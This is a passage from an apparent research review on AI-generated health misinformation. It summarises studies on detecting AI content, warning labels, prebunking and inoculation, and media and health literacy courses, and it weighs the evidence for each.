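A reader who could always tell AI-written messages from human ones could still believe bad advice. All the messages in Chen and Chiu's experiment were false, whoever wrote them, so a reader who correctly picked out the human ones and trusted them would have been misled every time. A reader who rejected everything synthetic could make the opposite mistake and dismiss legitimate health information. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, for example, describes a pilot study of synthetic doctors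 that present health information to patients in videos, with consent and without deception.

Spotting AI is clearly useful for exposing a false identity. If the face and voice of a known professor are synthetic, the professor's endorsement is worthless, and if "Dr Alejandro Gómez" is an AI character, he has no medical training. Either discovery should make a viewer look harder at the claim, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

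In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish university students one of three conversations about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One was accurate. The second made plausible claims that had no scientific support, such as that exercise can completely replace psychotherapy in clinical depression. The third was absurd, claiming that muscles' electromagnetic fields realign neural pathways. On average, the students rated the accurate conversation's credibility at 5.3 out of 7, the plausible one's at 3.7 and the absurd one's at 3.4.

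The students could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. However, their ratings of the two false conversations did not differ significantly, and the plausible one is probably more dangerous because a depressed patient might act on it. Students were also about as willing to share the false conversations as the accurate one.

Rządeczka and colleagues also measured intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Students who scored higher rated the false conversations as less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), while the correlation for the accurate conversation was close to zero. Humility made no difference to whether they recognised that AI was involved. If the result holds, humble people doubt bad advice without doubting everything. But each group had only 33 students, and the margins of error for the three correlations overlap, so the experiment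 can't establish that humility affects only how people judge false advice. The researchers also didn't try to change students' humility, so the study doesn't show how to make people humbler.

### Thinking that other people are easier to fool

People may not see the need to be vigilant if they think misinformation is a problem for others. The third-person effect is the tendency to believe that a message influences other people more than oneself. Chen and Chiu measured it by asking participants how much a health message would affect them and how much it would affect the general public, then subtracting the first answer from the second.

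The gap was wider among people who gave themselves higher ratings for AI knowledge, critical thinking and ability to verify information. Average accuracy in the experiment was only three points above chance. The gap was narrower among people who found the messages mentally demanding to judge, which suggests that difficulty makes people more realistic about their limits. It was also wider among people who felt confused and narrower among those who felt hopeful. Fear and anxiety had no significant effect.

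The belief had some benefits. People with a wider gap were less willing to forward the message unchanged and more willing to send it with a note of caution. They were also more supportive of AI labels and media literacy teaching, but less confident that the teaching would work. This complicates planning a literacy campaign, because its supporters may think the lessons are for other people and doubt that those people can learn.

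Experience with deepfakes may make people more overconfident. In the pilot study of physician avatars, participants who had seen deepfakes were 26% less likely to believe that an avatar could pass as real without disclosure. The researchers suspected overconfidence because these participants still rated the avatar as highly trustworthy.

### Attention, illness, age and deference

Paying more attention may not be enough for people to detect fakes, because experiments already demand more attention than scrolling does. Chen and Chiu kept each message on screen for at least a minute, and Barrington's listeners had to hear every clip to the end. Motivation doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research on political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than chance even with warnings or incentives. Some people do have an advantage. In their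 systematic review, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes list analytical thinking and familiarity with the person shown among the things that affect performance. Familiarity could help a patient whose own doctor appears in a deepfake, but not against an invented expert.

Illness probably changes how people judge health claims, but the evidence is thin. In Chen and Chiu's experiment, people with a chronic disease saw less difference between themselves and others when the message concerned treatment, so they may be more aware that such claims can reach them. That awareness might make patients careful, or it might reflect how much they want a treatment to work. The researchers excluded people being treated for a major disease and those with a cancer diagnosis in the family within the past six months. The precaution was reasonable, but a false cancer cure is most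 likely to harm the people it excluded.

Age seems to affect people's inclination to check AI content more than their ability to detect it. Gu, Zhuo and Jiang (2026) surveyed 594 people in a scenario experiment for *What Drives Users' Intention to Discern AI-Generated Health Misinformation?* and found that older users had weaker intentions to check AI health content. Among Barrington's listeners, aged 18 to 77, accuracy did not differ significantly by age. Neither result is conclusive, because Gu and colleagues measured intentions and most of Barrington's listeners were young, with an average age of 35.

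Deferring to apparent expertise makes people less inclined to check. Gu and colleagues found that the more capable people thought AI was at diagnosis, the less uncertain they felt and the less they intended to check. The sound of a voice may have a similar effect. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners who had not yet been told that some voices were synthetic rated both kinds of AI voice as more dominant than the human ones, and the generic kind as slightly more trustworthy. None of these experiments measured how much less wary patients become when a fake doctor adds a white coat and a title to such a voice.

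### "AI can make mistakes"

Chatbot companies commonly display a short line of this kind near the conversation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see only the short line or to read a set of cards first. Each card described a risk, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. Everyone then saw the same five conversations on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

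The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, an effect of 0.45 SD. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI risks in general. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. Since every participant saw at least the short line, the experiment can't show whether the line by itself has any effect.

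The cards lowered trust, but they may not have improved judgement. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether readers could tell a good answer from a bad one. The whole effect could therefore be a change in response bias, like that of the man who became suspicious after the news report. Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but few explained what they would verify or how.

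The warning reached some of the people who needed it. Among participants who saw only the short line, those who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought the least informed participants' trust closer to that of the better informed. Confidence about when to use chatbots rose only among the better informed, who perhaps already knew enough to act on a warning. The third-person effect also appeared here. One participant wrote that "None of these are of large concern to me personally" but was worried about other users.

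### Offering a better source

People need a reliable source to check a claim against, and those who already follow unreliable accounts may not want one. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) tested this on X in February 2025 by buying advertisements aimed at followers of five large accounts that had spread false health stories. Two of the four advertisements invited people to follow the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, and two promoted Those Nerdy Girls, a team of women scientists who explain health research. In each pair, one advertisement was neutral and the other appealed to independence by urging readers to break out of their information bubble. The experiment did not include AI-made content.

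The advertisements had 28,582 views and 296 clicks, a click rate of 1.04%. The independence message for the CDC had the highest rate, at 1.56%. The researchers could count new followers only for Those Nerdy Girls, because X had restricted access to follower data and the CDC declined to share its list. That account gained three followers, at a cost of about $164 each. The CDC advertisements drew 178 clicks, so they produced at most 178 new followers, and probably far fewer.

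Kurek and colleagues conclude that misinformation networks resist this kind of nudge. Their figures also support a simpler explanation, that the followers of these accounts ignored the advertisements about as often as anyone does. Industry reports put the average click rate for advertisements on X at between 0.8% and 1%. It remains unclear whether a friend's recommendation or a change in the feed would have worked better.

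A follow-up survey of 400 X users who were sceptical of vaccines or mistrusted science found some reasons. Many said they were reluctant to act on any advertisement. They were more likely to say that the CDC did not match their interests, and many openly distrusted it. They hesitated over Those Nerdy Girls because they had never heard of them. The same difficulty affects the common advice to check health claims with a trusted source, because the patient may already have rejected the official source that a doctor would suggest.

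## Does warning people in advance work?

Kurek and colleagues needed people to follow a better source, and almost nobody did. Prebunking requires less of people because the warning comes to them, often as a short video in their feed. If it works, they already have an answer when they see the false claim. Psychologists have tested prebunking in dozens of experiments, and Google has shown it to millions of people in advertisements. But few of these tests used AI-made content, and even fewer used AI-made health content.

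### How a prebunk works

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire set out in the 1960s. He argued that people can build up resistance to persuasion by meeting a weak version of an argument together with the reasons it fails, much as a vaccine uses a weakened pathogen to prepare the body for the real one. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, this method could help even when the false message fits what someone already believes.

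*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports on a 19-second Instagram advertisement that began by warning viewers that social media posts may try to manipulate people's emotions, which gave them a reason to be on guard. It then showed a weakened example, the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", which uses fear as real health scares do but is too absurd to do much harm. It ended with a refutation, explaining that the headline offers fear in place of evidence, which gave viewers a counterargument.

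Some prebunks supply the counterargument, usually in a text or video. Others, often games or quizzes, get people to work it out themselves. Prebunks also differ in what they warn about, as these made-up examples show.

| Target | Example of a warning | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | "You may hear that the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no such link." | Someone has to know the claim in advance |
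| A technique | "Be careful with videos that frighten you and then offer a product." | Viewers have to recognise the technique for themselves, and honest videos sometimes use it too |
| A source | "Some doctors in your feed are AI characters with no medical training." | It doesn't explain what is wrong with the claim |

Warning people about a claim in advance requires knowing what the claim will be, which is easier in health than in breaking news because AI-generated doctors mostly repeat old claims. A health agency could write a refutation of the alkaline cancer diet today and use it for years, even as new AI-generated doctors promote the diet.

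### Tests with health misinformation

The experiment closest to an ordinary medical decision was about breast cancer screening. In *Investigating the Potential of Inoculation Messages and Self-Affirmation*, Iles, Gillman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 854 women, recruited online, to read either a control message or one describing five common features of misinformation. All of them then read an article with misinformation about screening. The women who had read the warning resisted the article more, and it did less damage to their attitudes and intentions.

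Iles and colleagues also asked some of the women to affirm their own values first, because people who feel secure may be less defensive about threatening information. This gave no protection. The warning worked better among women who said they habitually affirm themselves, so it may be least helpful to those who find health information most threatening.

The study shows that a general lesson can protect people against a specific health claim, at least for a few minutes. But every woman read a misleading article, so the study can't show whether the lesson would also have made them doubt accurate advice about screening. It also measured intentions rather than attendance, and it predates ChatGPT.

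A smaller experiment, *Testing a perspective-taking inoculation intervention against multimodal health misinformation*, gave 174 people either an inoculation exercise or a lesson in designing social media messages, and tested them before and after. The inoculated group became better at detecting health misinformation in text and images, by 0.37 SD. But the control group improved too, and the difference between the groups was not significant, so the gain may not have come from the inoculation.

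The wider literature has similar gaps. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies, 15 of them on health, with 42,530 participants in total. Only 12 studies reported how well people told credible information from false, and 35 measured the effect immediately.

### Discrediting AI as a source

If AI writes much of the misinformation, an obvious warning is that AI is unreliable. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this warning in two experiments with American adults, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They avoided health partly because false health claims could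 harm the participants.

Before reading the article, some of the 603 participants in the first experiment read a 174-word warning that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes invent facts. Others saw ChatGPT's usual one-line disclaimer after the article. Everyone then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with claims, for example that lower taxes for corporations would benefit all of society. The long warning reduced trust in AI, but participants relied on the article's arguments just as much. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

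The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer warning that described these tricks. After the article, some participants also read a 77-word correction, which said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised the criticisms of the theory.

| What participants received | Reliance on the article, compared with no intervention |
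|---|---|
| Warning about AI beforehand | 0.25 SD lower, not statistically significant |
| Correction afterwards | 0.36 SD lower, significant |
| Both | Lower than with either alone, and no longer distinguishable from people who never read the misleading article |

This doesn't prove that correcting people afterwards is better than warning them beforehand, because the difference between the warning and the correction was not significant. The two also differed in more than timing, since the warning cast doubt on the source and the correction rebutted the arguments. A warning that explained the flaws in trickle-down economics might have worked as well as the correction. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants became suspicious of the article but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with it. Many patients would have the same difficulty with a false claim about insulin.

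A broader review seems more encouraging. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) summarises 24 randomised trials of AI-generated misinformation with more than 33,000 participants. Information given beforehand, such as a brief explanation of how AI systems generate content or a reminder that they make mistakes, lowered the perceived credibility of the misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 SD. But these trials measured how credible people found the message, whereas Spearing and colleagues measured what people concluded about the subject. Someone can rate an article as less credible and still accept its conclusion.

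Source warnings may be more useful when people are choosing what to read. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that warning people about dubious experts made them less likely to choose unreliable sources, but did not neutralise the misinformation in those sources. Such warnings could help a patient scanning search results, but would help less on TikTok, where the next video starts without the viewer choosing it.

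### Teaching the persuasion playbook

The most direct test of using warnings about persuasion techniques to counter AI-written falsehoods appeared in October 2026. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages. About 17% of the claims concerned health. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals were the most common strategies, each appearing in roughly 65% of claims.

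The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. One group received the full briefing, which described the 13 groups of strategies, let people practise spotting them on three claims, and reminded them that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. The others received only part of the briefing, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each person rated how believable 20 claims about recent events were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones.

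Guo and colleagues measured discernment as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. On topics that people found unfamiliar, it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), while on familiar topics it made almost no difference. Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups.

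The gain on unfamiliar topics is plausible, because someone who knows nothing about a claim can judge it only by its style. But the gain is uncertain, because people reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have affected their answers, and 85% of those assigned to the strategy lessons finished, compared with 92% of the others. Few people seemed to apply the lesson. Only 4.1% of the fully briefed group's explanations for their ratings of false claims named a strategy from the briefing, though this was three times the share among people who weren't briefed.

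Guo and colleagues had earlier given the same briefing to GPT-4o-mini, which answered as simulated American adults. The briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points, more than five times its effect in real people, so testing it only on simulated people would have greatly overestimated its effect.

### From the laboratory to the feed

In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, a psychologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues tried prebunking on YouTube. They first tested short videos about manipulation techniques in six controlled experiments with 6,464 participants, according to the University of Bristol's *Experiment on YouTube shows potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*. They then showed two of the videos as advertisements to around a million American adults who watched political news. One was about emotional language and the other about false dilemmas, which wrongly present two options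 as the only ones.

Within 24 hours of seeing the videos, some viewers answered a quiz question about which manipulation technique a headline used. They did about 5% to 10% better than people who had not seen them. If that meant five more correct answers per hundred people, and the effect held for everyone the campaign reached, about 50,000 more people in a million could name the technique the next day, which is a lot for a cheap advertisement. But the researchers could not measure whether viewers went on to watch fewer misleading videos, because social media companies rarely share such data. Google later ran a similar campaign that reached 21 million Germans, and again measured its effect by asking people about manipulation techniques.

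The Instagram advertisement with the yoga headline produced a larger gain. It reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 in February 2025. Afterwards, 59.6% of the viewers who answered a poll recognised emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. At $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign would have cost roughly $7,300, or about 16 cents for each person who watched at least half of the advertisement.

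That 21-point gain probably overstates the effect. The researchers polled only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those the video reached, and these viewers were probably more interested in manipulation than the control group. Fewer than 1% of each group answered. The poll was one two-option question about one manipulative headline, so someone who had become more suspicious of every headline would have got it right.

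Video length also seems to matter. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, ran 13 surveys with 19,735 people. Fifty-second videos made people better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones and at deciding what to share. Twenty-second versions helped people name the technique but mostly did not help them tell the posts apart. The Instagram advertisement was about as long as the shorter versions, and its poll measured only whether people could name the technique.

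It is also harder to notice a trick while scrolling than to recognise it in a quiz. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 3,832 participants, showing the emotional-language video partway through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when researchers had written every post in the feed to test emotional manipulation, and the reduction was a modest 0.16 SD. The effect disappeared when the feed contained real posts or invented posts using other tricks. A real TikTok feed is even more distracting, since a fake doctor may appear between a recipe and a football clip.

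Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran two video advertising campaigns on X, drawing on a list of 967,640 users, mostly followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of posts with links pointed to unreliable sites in both the treated and control groups. However, X's advertising system showed the videos to only about 7.5% of the people on the list, and the researchers didn't know which ones. The study could have detected only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence about whether the video works.

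### How quickly the effect fades

Estimates of how long the effects of prebunking last range from two days to several months. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which the effect of the emotional-language video faded within 48 hours. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (APA), reports that effects last at least a week, and three months or more if people receive brief reminders.

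The Instagram study found a longer effect. Five months after the campaign, 66.4% of the treated group and 44.0% of the control group answered a poll correctly, almost the same difference as in the first poll. The researchers think a lesson about a single technique may be easier to remember. They also acknowledge that people who answered the second poll may have been more motivated, and they could not tell whether anyone had answered both polls.

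Reminders seem to work mainly by refreshing people's memory. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments with 11,759 Americans. In the final video-based experiment, a reminder of what people had learned preserved the full effect after 30 days. A reminder about the threat of misinformation, or a second showing of the original video, preserved about 86% of it. These differences are uncertain because as many as 60% of participants in one experiment had dropped out by day 30. If the finding is right, a health agency would need to remind people about once a month, but the reminders could be shorter than the original lesson.

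### Does prebunking make people doubt everything?

The most serious criticism of prebunking is that it can make people more suspicious without making them better judges of what is true. The psychologists Modirrousta-Galian and Higham made this case in 2023 by reanalysing earlier experiments, several of them on games such as Bad News, in which the player pretends to be a producer of fake news. They measured people's ability to tell true from false separately from their general tendency to call items false. The games increased that tendency, even for true items, but did not improve the ability. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar result from a separate experiment.

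Guo and colleagues cite Hoes and colleagues (2024), who found that fact-checks and media-literacy tips corrected false beliefs but also increased scepticism. These interventions were not inoculation games, so the finding supports a general worry about warnings more than it counts against prebunking in particular.

Prebunking researchers replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) used the critics' approach to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without increasing response bias. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, treats this as a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. Two of the meta-analysis's researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and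 Sander van der Linden, helped develop the interventions it assesses, but its size still counts in its favour.

Part of the disagreement comes from the test items. A lesson about a technique will improve scores if the false items contain obvious examples of it and the true ones don't, but it will help less if both are written in a similar style. According to the APA statement, a test with more false items than true ones can itself make people more sceptical. Guo and colleagues used nearly twice as many false claims as true ones and still found no loss of belief in the true ones, which makes their result more reassuring.

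The wording of a lesson can also keep people from becoming too suspicious of true claims. Pennycook and colleagues (2024) found that inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people tell true news from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. The reminder in the playbook briefing that persuasive claims can be true has a similar purpose. It is especially useful in health, because good public health advertisements may also use a doctor and an emotional story.

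The risk seems greater when a warning is about AI in general. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers became more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. Zhou's warning cards lowered trust in health chatbots without making people more confident about when to rely on them. Telling people that AI can deceive them doesn't give them a way to check a particular claim.

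### Health behaviour and AI-made video

Evidence that prebunking changes what people do about their health is weak. The APA statement says that inoculation can protect people's intentions to get vaccinated, and Iles and colleagues found a similar benefit for intentions about breast screening. But people often don't act on their intentions, and the statement also cautions that correcting false beliefs may not be enough to change behaviour without other help, such as counselling or incentives. None of the experiments described above recorded whether anyone got vaccinated, kept an appointment or decided against buying a supplement.

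There is some direct evidence on AI-made video, though not about health. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, 297 people watched either an inoculation video, which analyzed a weakened example of a deepfake, or a control video. They then classified ten videos as real or fake. The inoculated group was more accurate by 0.63 SD, a larger effect than most in this literature. It is unknown whether the effect would last or hold for better deepfakes.

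A deepfake may influence people even when they recognize it as fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a video in which a fictional official, John Carter, admitted to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. Before watching, participants received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was one. The researchers also gave the specific warning to some viewers of the real video. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

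| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group, who couldn't hear the confession over background noise, gave an average rating of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed more than 60% of the deepfake's effect, but people who had been told it was fake still thought Carter was probably guilty, including many who believed the warning. The general warning also made people doubt the real video, about half as much as it made them doubt the deepfake. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and because Carter was fictional, some may have assumed that they were supposed to find him guilty.

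Similarly, a woman who knows that the menopause video of Professor Taylor-Robinson is a deepfake might still think that a probiotic could help. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that she needs accurate information about the probiotic as well as a warning that the video is fake.

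## Does teaching media and health literacy work?

Literacy teaching is meant to help people judge a claim even if no one has warned them about it. Health literacy is the ability to find health information and judge its quality, and media literacy is the ability to evaluate messages in print and online. The two increasingly overlap, according to the APA's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

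Governments have mostly adopted long courses, but researchers have mostly tested much shorter interventions. New Jersey requires media literacy lessons from kindergarten onwards, and Finnish schools have taught the subject for years. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists typical experiments on "media literacy" or "digital literacy". One consisted of a single tweet, and the longest lasted an hour.

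### Brief tips

In the best-known experiment on tips, Guess and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to read either ten tips from a Facebook campaign against false news or no tips. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) summarises the tips, which told readers to look closely at web addresses and sources, examine the evidence and check whether other outlets had reported the story. Everyone then rated the accuracy of mainstream and false headlines.

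Media literacy tips take minutes to read and cost almost nothing. They have improved discernment of political news in the United States and several other countries, and the improvement seems to last for several weeks. In India, Guess and colleagues found a gain of only 0.11 SD among urban, English-speaking internet users, and no effect when they gave people tips in person.

The results for health news are less encouraging. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that American adults who received such a lesson became more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* offers a likely explanation from research on lying. People normally assume that others are telling the truth, and a short list of warning signs may make them doubt honest messages as well as dishonest ones.

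### Four months of classes in Bihar

Amar and colleagues tested a much longer course in Bihar, India's poorest state. They randomly assigned 583 villages, with about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18, to one of two free after-school programmes offered by a state agency. In half the villages, students took four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. In the others, students took four conversational English classes, so both groups spent the same time with a teacher and classmates.

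The first class explained what misinformation is and the harm it does, and the second covered biases in people's thinking and in the news. The third taught students to check sources and decide what to share. The last covered vaccines and family conversations, and students acted out a dinner where a child has to respond to a parent who has shared a false claim. Nearly all the examples concerned health.

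Afterwards, students judged eight health stories, four of them true. The false ones included claims that cow urine cures COVID-19 and that papaya leaves cure dengue. Only two of the eight had come up in class, and the result held without those two. Four months after the course, the researchers telephoned a random subset of 2,059 students and one parent or guardian of each.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | Four months later |
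|---|---|---|
| Telling true health stories from false ones | 0.32 SD better | 0.26 SD better |
| Deciding which stories to share | 0.21 SD better | – |
| Judging which sources to trust | 0.21 SD better | 0.10 SD better |
| Health preferences | 0.21 SD better | – |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | – | 0.31 SD better |
| Parents telling true health stories from false ones | – | 0.27 SD better |
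| Acting against misinformation | No overall effect | – |

The researchers estimate that the course moved the median student to the 61st percentile of the comparison group. Almost all of the gain came from disbelieving false stories. Students who took the course also doubted true stories slightly more at first, but that difference had disappeared four months later. This is a better pattern than the cancer news result, because students could still recognize false stories after their extra doubt about true ones had faded.

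India held a general election between the two surveys, and the taught students were better at judging stories that had gone viral during it. This is the most surprising result, since the classes had avoided politics. Parents may have learned from the homework and handouts that students took home.

The measure of health preferences combined interest in health news, beliefs about vaccine safety, and willingness to rely on healers or home remedies for serious illness. All of these are stated attitudes. Amar and colleagues wanted to track actual vaccinations but could not get the records.

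They also recruited the misinformation teachers and the English teachers separately, so better teaching could explain part of the difference. But the estimates include students who skipped classes. Only about 53% attended all four, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The course prepared students for rumours, and only 19% of them used the internet at the start. Part of what they learned might make them more likely to believe a deepfake doctor. In one exercise, the researchers asked whom students would trust if a relative fell ill, and counted trust in television doctors as a good answer. That is sensible advice in a village where the alternative is an unqualified healer, but people who learn to trust doctors on a screen also need to know that such a doctor may be AI-generated.

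### Ten lessons in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda

The Informed Health Choices project teaches students to ask what evidence supports a treatment, whoever recommends it. Its secondary school course covers nine ideas in ten 40-minute lessons. Students learn, for example, that personal experience alone is a poor basis for a claim, that a new or technologically impressive treatment may be no better than an old one, and that judging a treatment requires comparing it with something else. They can apply these ideas without recognizing that content is AI-generated. A student could ask "Dr Alejandro Gómez" for evidence comparing cancer patients who ate his four fruits with similar patients who did not.

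*Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 244 schools with 11,344 students to teach the course or carry on as usual. Teachers assigned to the course attended a two- or three-day workshop and received digital lesson plans. Students then took a test of 18 multiple-choice questions and needed nine correct answers to pass. Just after the lessons, 58% of the taught students passed, and the course had raised the pass rate by about 33 percentage points.

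A year later, the gain was smaller but still large. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024) found that 52.6% of taught students passed, compared with 28.7% of the others (*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*). In Kenya alone, the shares were 53.2% and 32.2% (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*). In Rwanda, they were 50.5% and 19.5% (*What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*).

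A pass is a modest achievement. Someone who guessed every answer would get six right on average. After a year, the untaught students averaged seven correct answers and the taught students nine. Only 15.5% of the taught students got the 14 correct answers that the researchers counted as mastery, compared with 2.4% in other schools.

Students had the most trouble with the idea that treatments rarely have large, dramatic effects. After a year, 29% of taught students answered both questions on it correctly, the lowest share for any of the nine ideas. In Kenya, taught students did barely better on it than untaught students. Students would probably need this idea most against AI-generated doctors, one of which promised that all cancer could disappear within 24 hours.

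About 27% of students did not take the second test. In Kenya, those who dropped out had scored about 5% lower on the first. Even under the researchers' worst-case assumptions about the missing students, the taught group's average score was 11 percentage points higher.

The pooled follow-up is also unusual because the researchers looked for harm. About 18% of taught students found the lessons stressful, and 26% reported some other disadvantage. Most had challenged a teacher, parent or friend because of what they had learned, and 14% to 20% found that a bad experience. Half of the teachers had seen students sometimes or often rely on the unreliable claims used as examples in the lessons. The researchers did not ask the same question in the untaught schools, so it is hard to know whether the lessons spread those claims or students already believed them.

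### Dose, setting or test?

These results are very different from those of single sessions. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) tested an hour of training, also in Bihar, during the 2019 general election. Interviewers taught some of the 1,224 participants two ways to verify information, corrected four false political stories and left a leaflet of tips. Two weeks later, trained participants were on average no better than untrained participants at identifying misinformation. Trained supporters of the ruling party had become worse at recognising false stories that suited their side.

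*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025) compared Swedish classes that spent one lesson on the Bad News game or a fact-checking workshop with classes that did neither. Three months later, neither lesson had significantly improved how well students judged credible and misleading news.

One explanation for the difference is the amount of teaching. The students in Bihar had up to six hours, and those in East Africa nearly seven. An earlier Informed Health Choices course for Ugandan primary schools lasted 12 hours, and its effects seemed to fade less. In Amar's data, students needed at least two classes to show any effect and three for most effects. But students chose how often to attend, and those who came more often may have been keener and learned faster anyway.

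The setting may also matter. The Bihar classes offered classmates, a government certificate and teachers the organisers chose from 400 applicants. Badrinathan's interviewers met adults at home during an election and asked them to doubt stories about their own party. Teenagers may also be less attached to their beliefs than adults. But politics alone can't explain the difference, because the Bihar classes improved judgement of political stories too.

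The third explanation is that the Informed Health Choices test covered exactly the nine ideas taught in the lessons. Tests matched to the lessons tend to show larger effects than general ones. Chesire and colleagues acknowledge this in the Kenyan report, although they kept the questions from teachers until the lessons were over. This objection applies less to the Bihar test, because most of its stories were new to the students.

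Timing also affects the result. Earlier studies of the Bad News game and the fact-checking workshop found gains, but they tested students within days rather than after three months, as in the Swedish study. The Swedish study could also easily have missed a small benefit, because Nygren and Efimova planned for 1,000 students but could match the results of only 459. The school also managed part of the class allocation, so the study was not fully randomised.

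Dose seems the most plausible of the three, but no trial has varied dose alone. Amar and colleagues could not afford to, and they can't say whether six hours of video lessons without a teacher or classmates would have worked.

### Lessons about deepfakes

Some courses teach people to recognise AI-made content rather than weak claims. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none.

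- One group read a description of common errors in AI-made images, such as inconsistent lighting or impossible anatomy.
- Another read the same description with example images.
- A third played a game in which they had to find the errors.
- A fourth judged images over several rounds and received feedback, without any tips.
- The last read an explanation of how AI generates images.

Participants then judged 15 images as real or fake. The lessons made them up to 13 percentage points better at identifying deepfake images without reducing their trust in real ones.

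The second part of that result matters because earlier lessons had not achieved it. Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment in which tips about deepfake images improved detection but also made people worse at recognising real images. Their own lessons were deliberately short and simple, with only a few errors to look for. People rarely search for such errors unprompted. In one study that Geissler and colleagues describe, only 2% of participants used a systematic strategy such as zooming in, although it helped those who did.

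The experiment used still images, and the lessons were not about health. Fake doctors on TikTok appear in video, and a cloned voice over real footage might contain none of the visual errors people had learned to look for. Those errors may also become less common as image generators improve, so schools would have to keep revising the lesson. The Informed Health Choices lesson on comparing treatments should stay useful much longer.

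### When the teacher is AI-made

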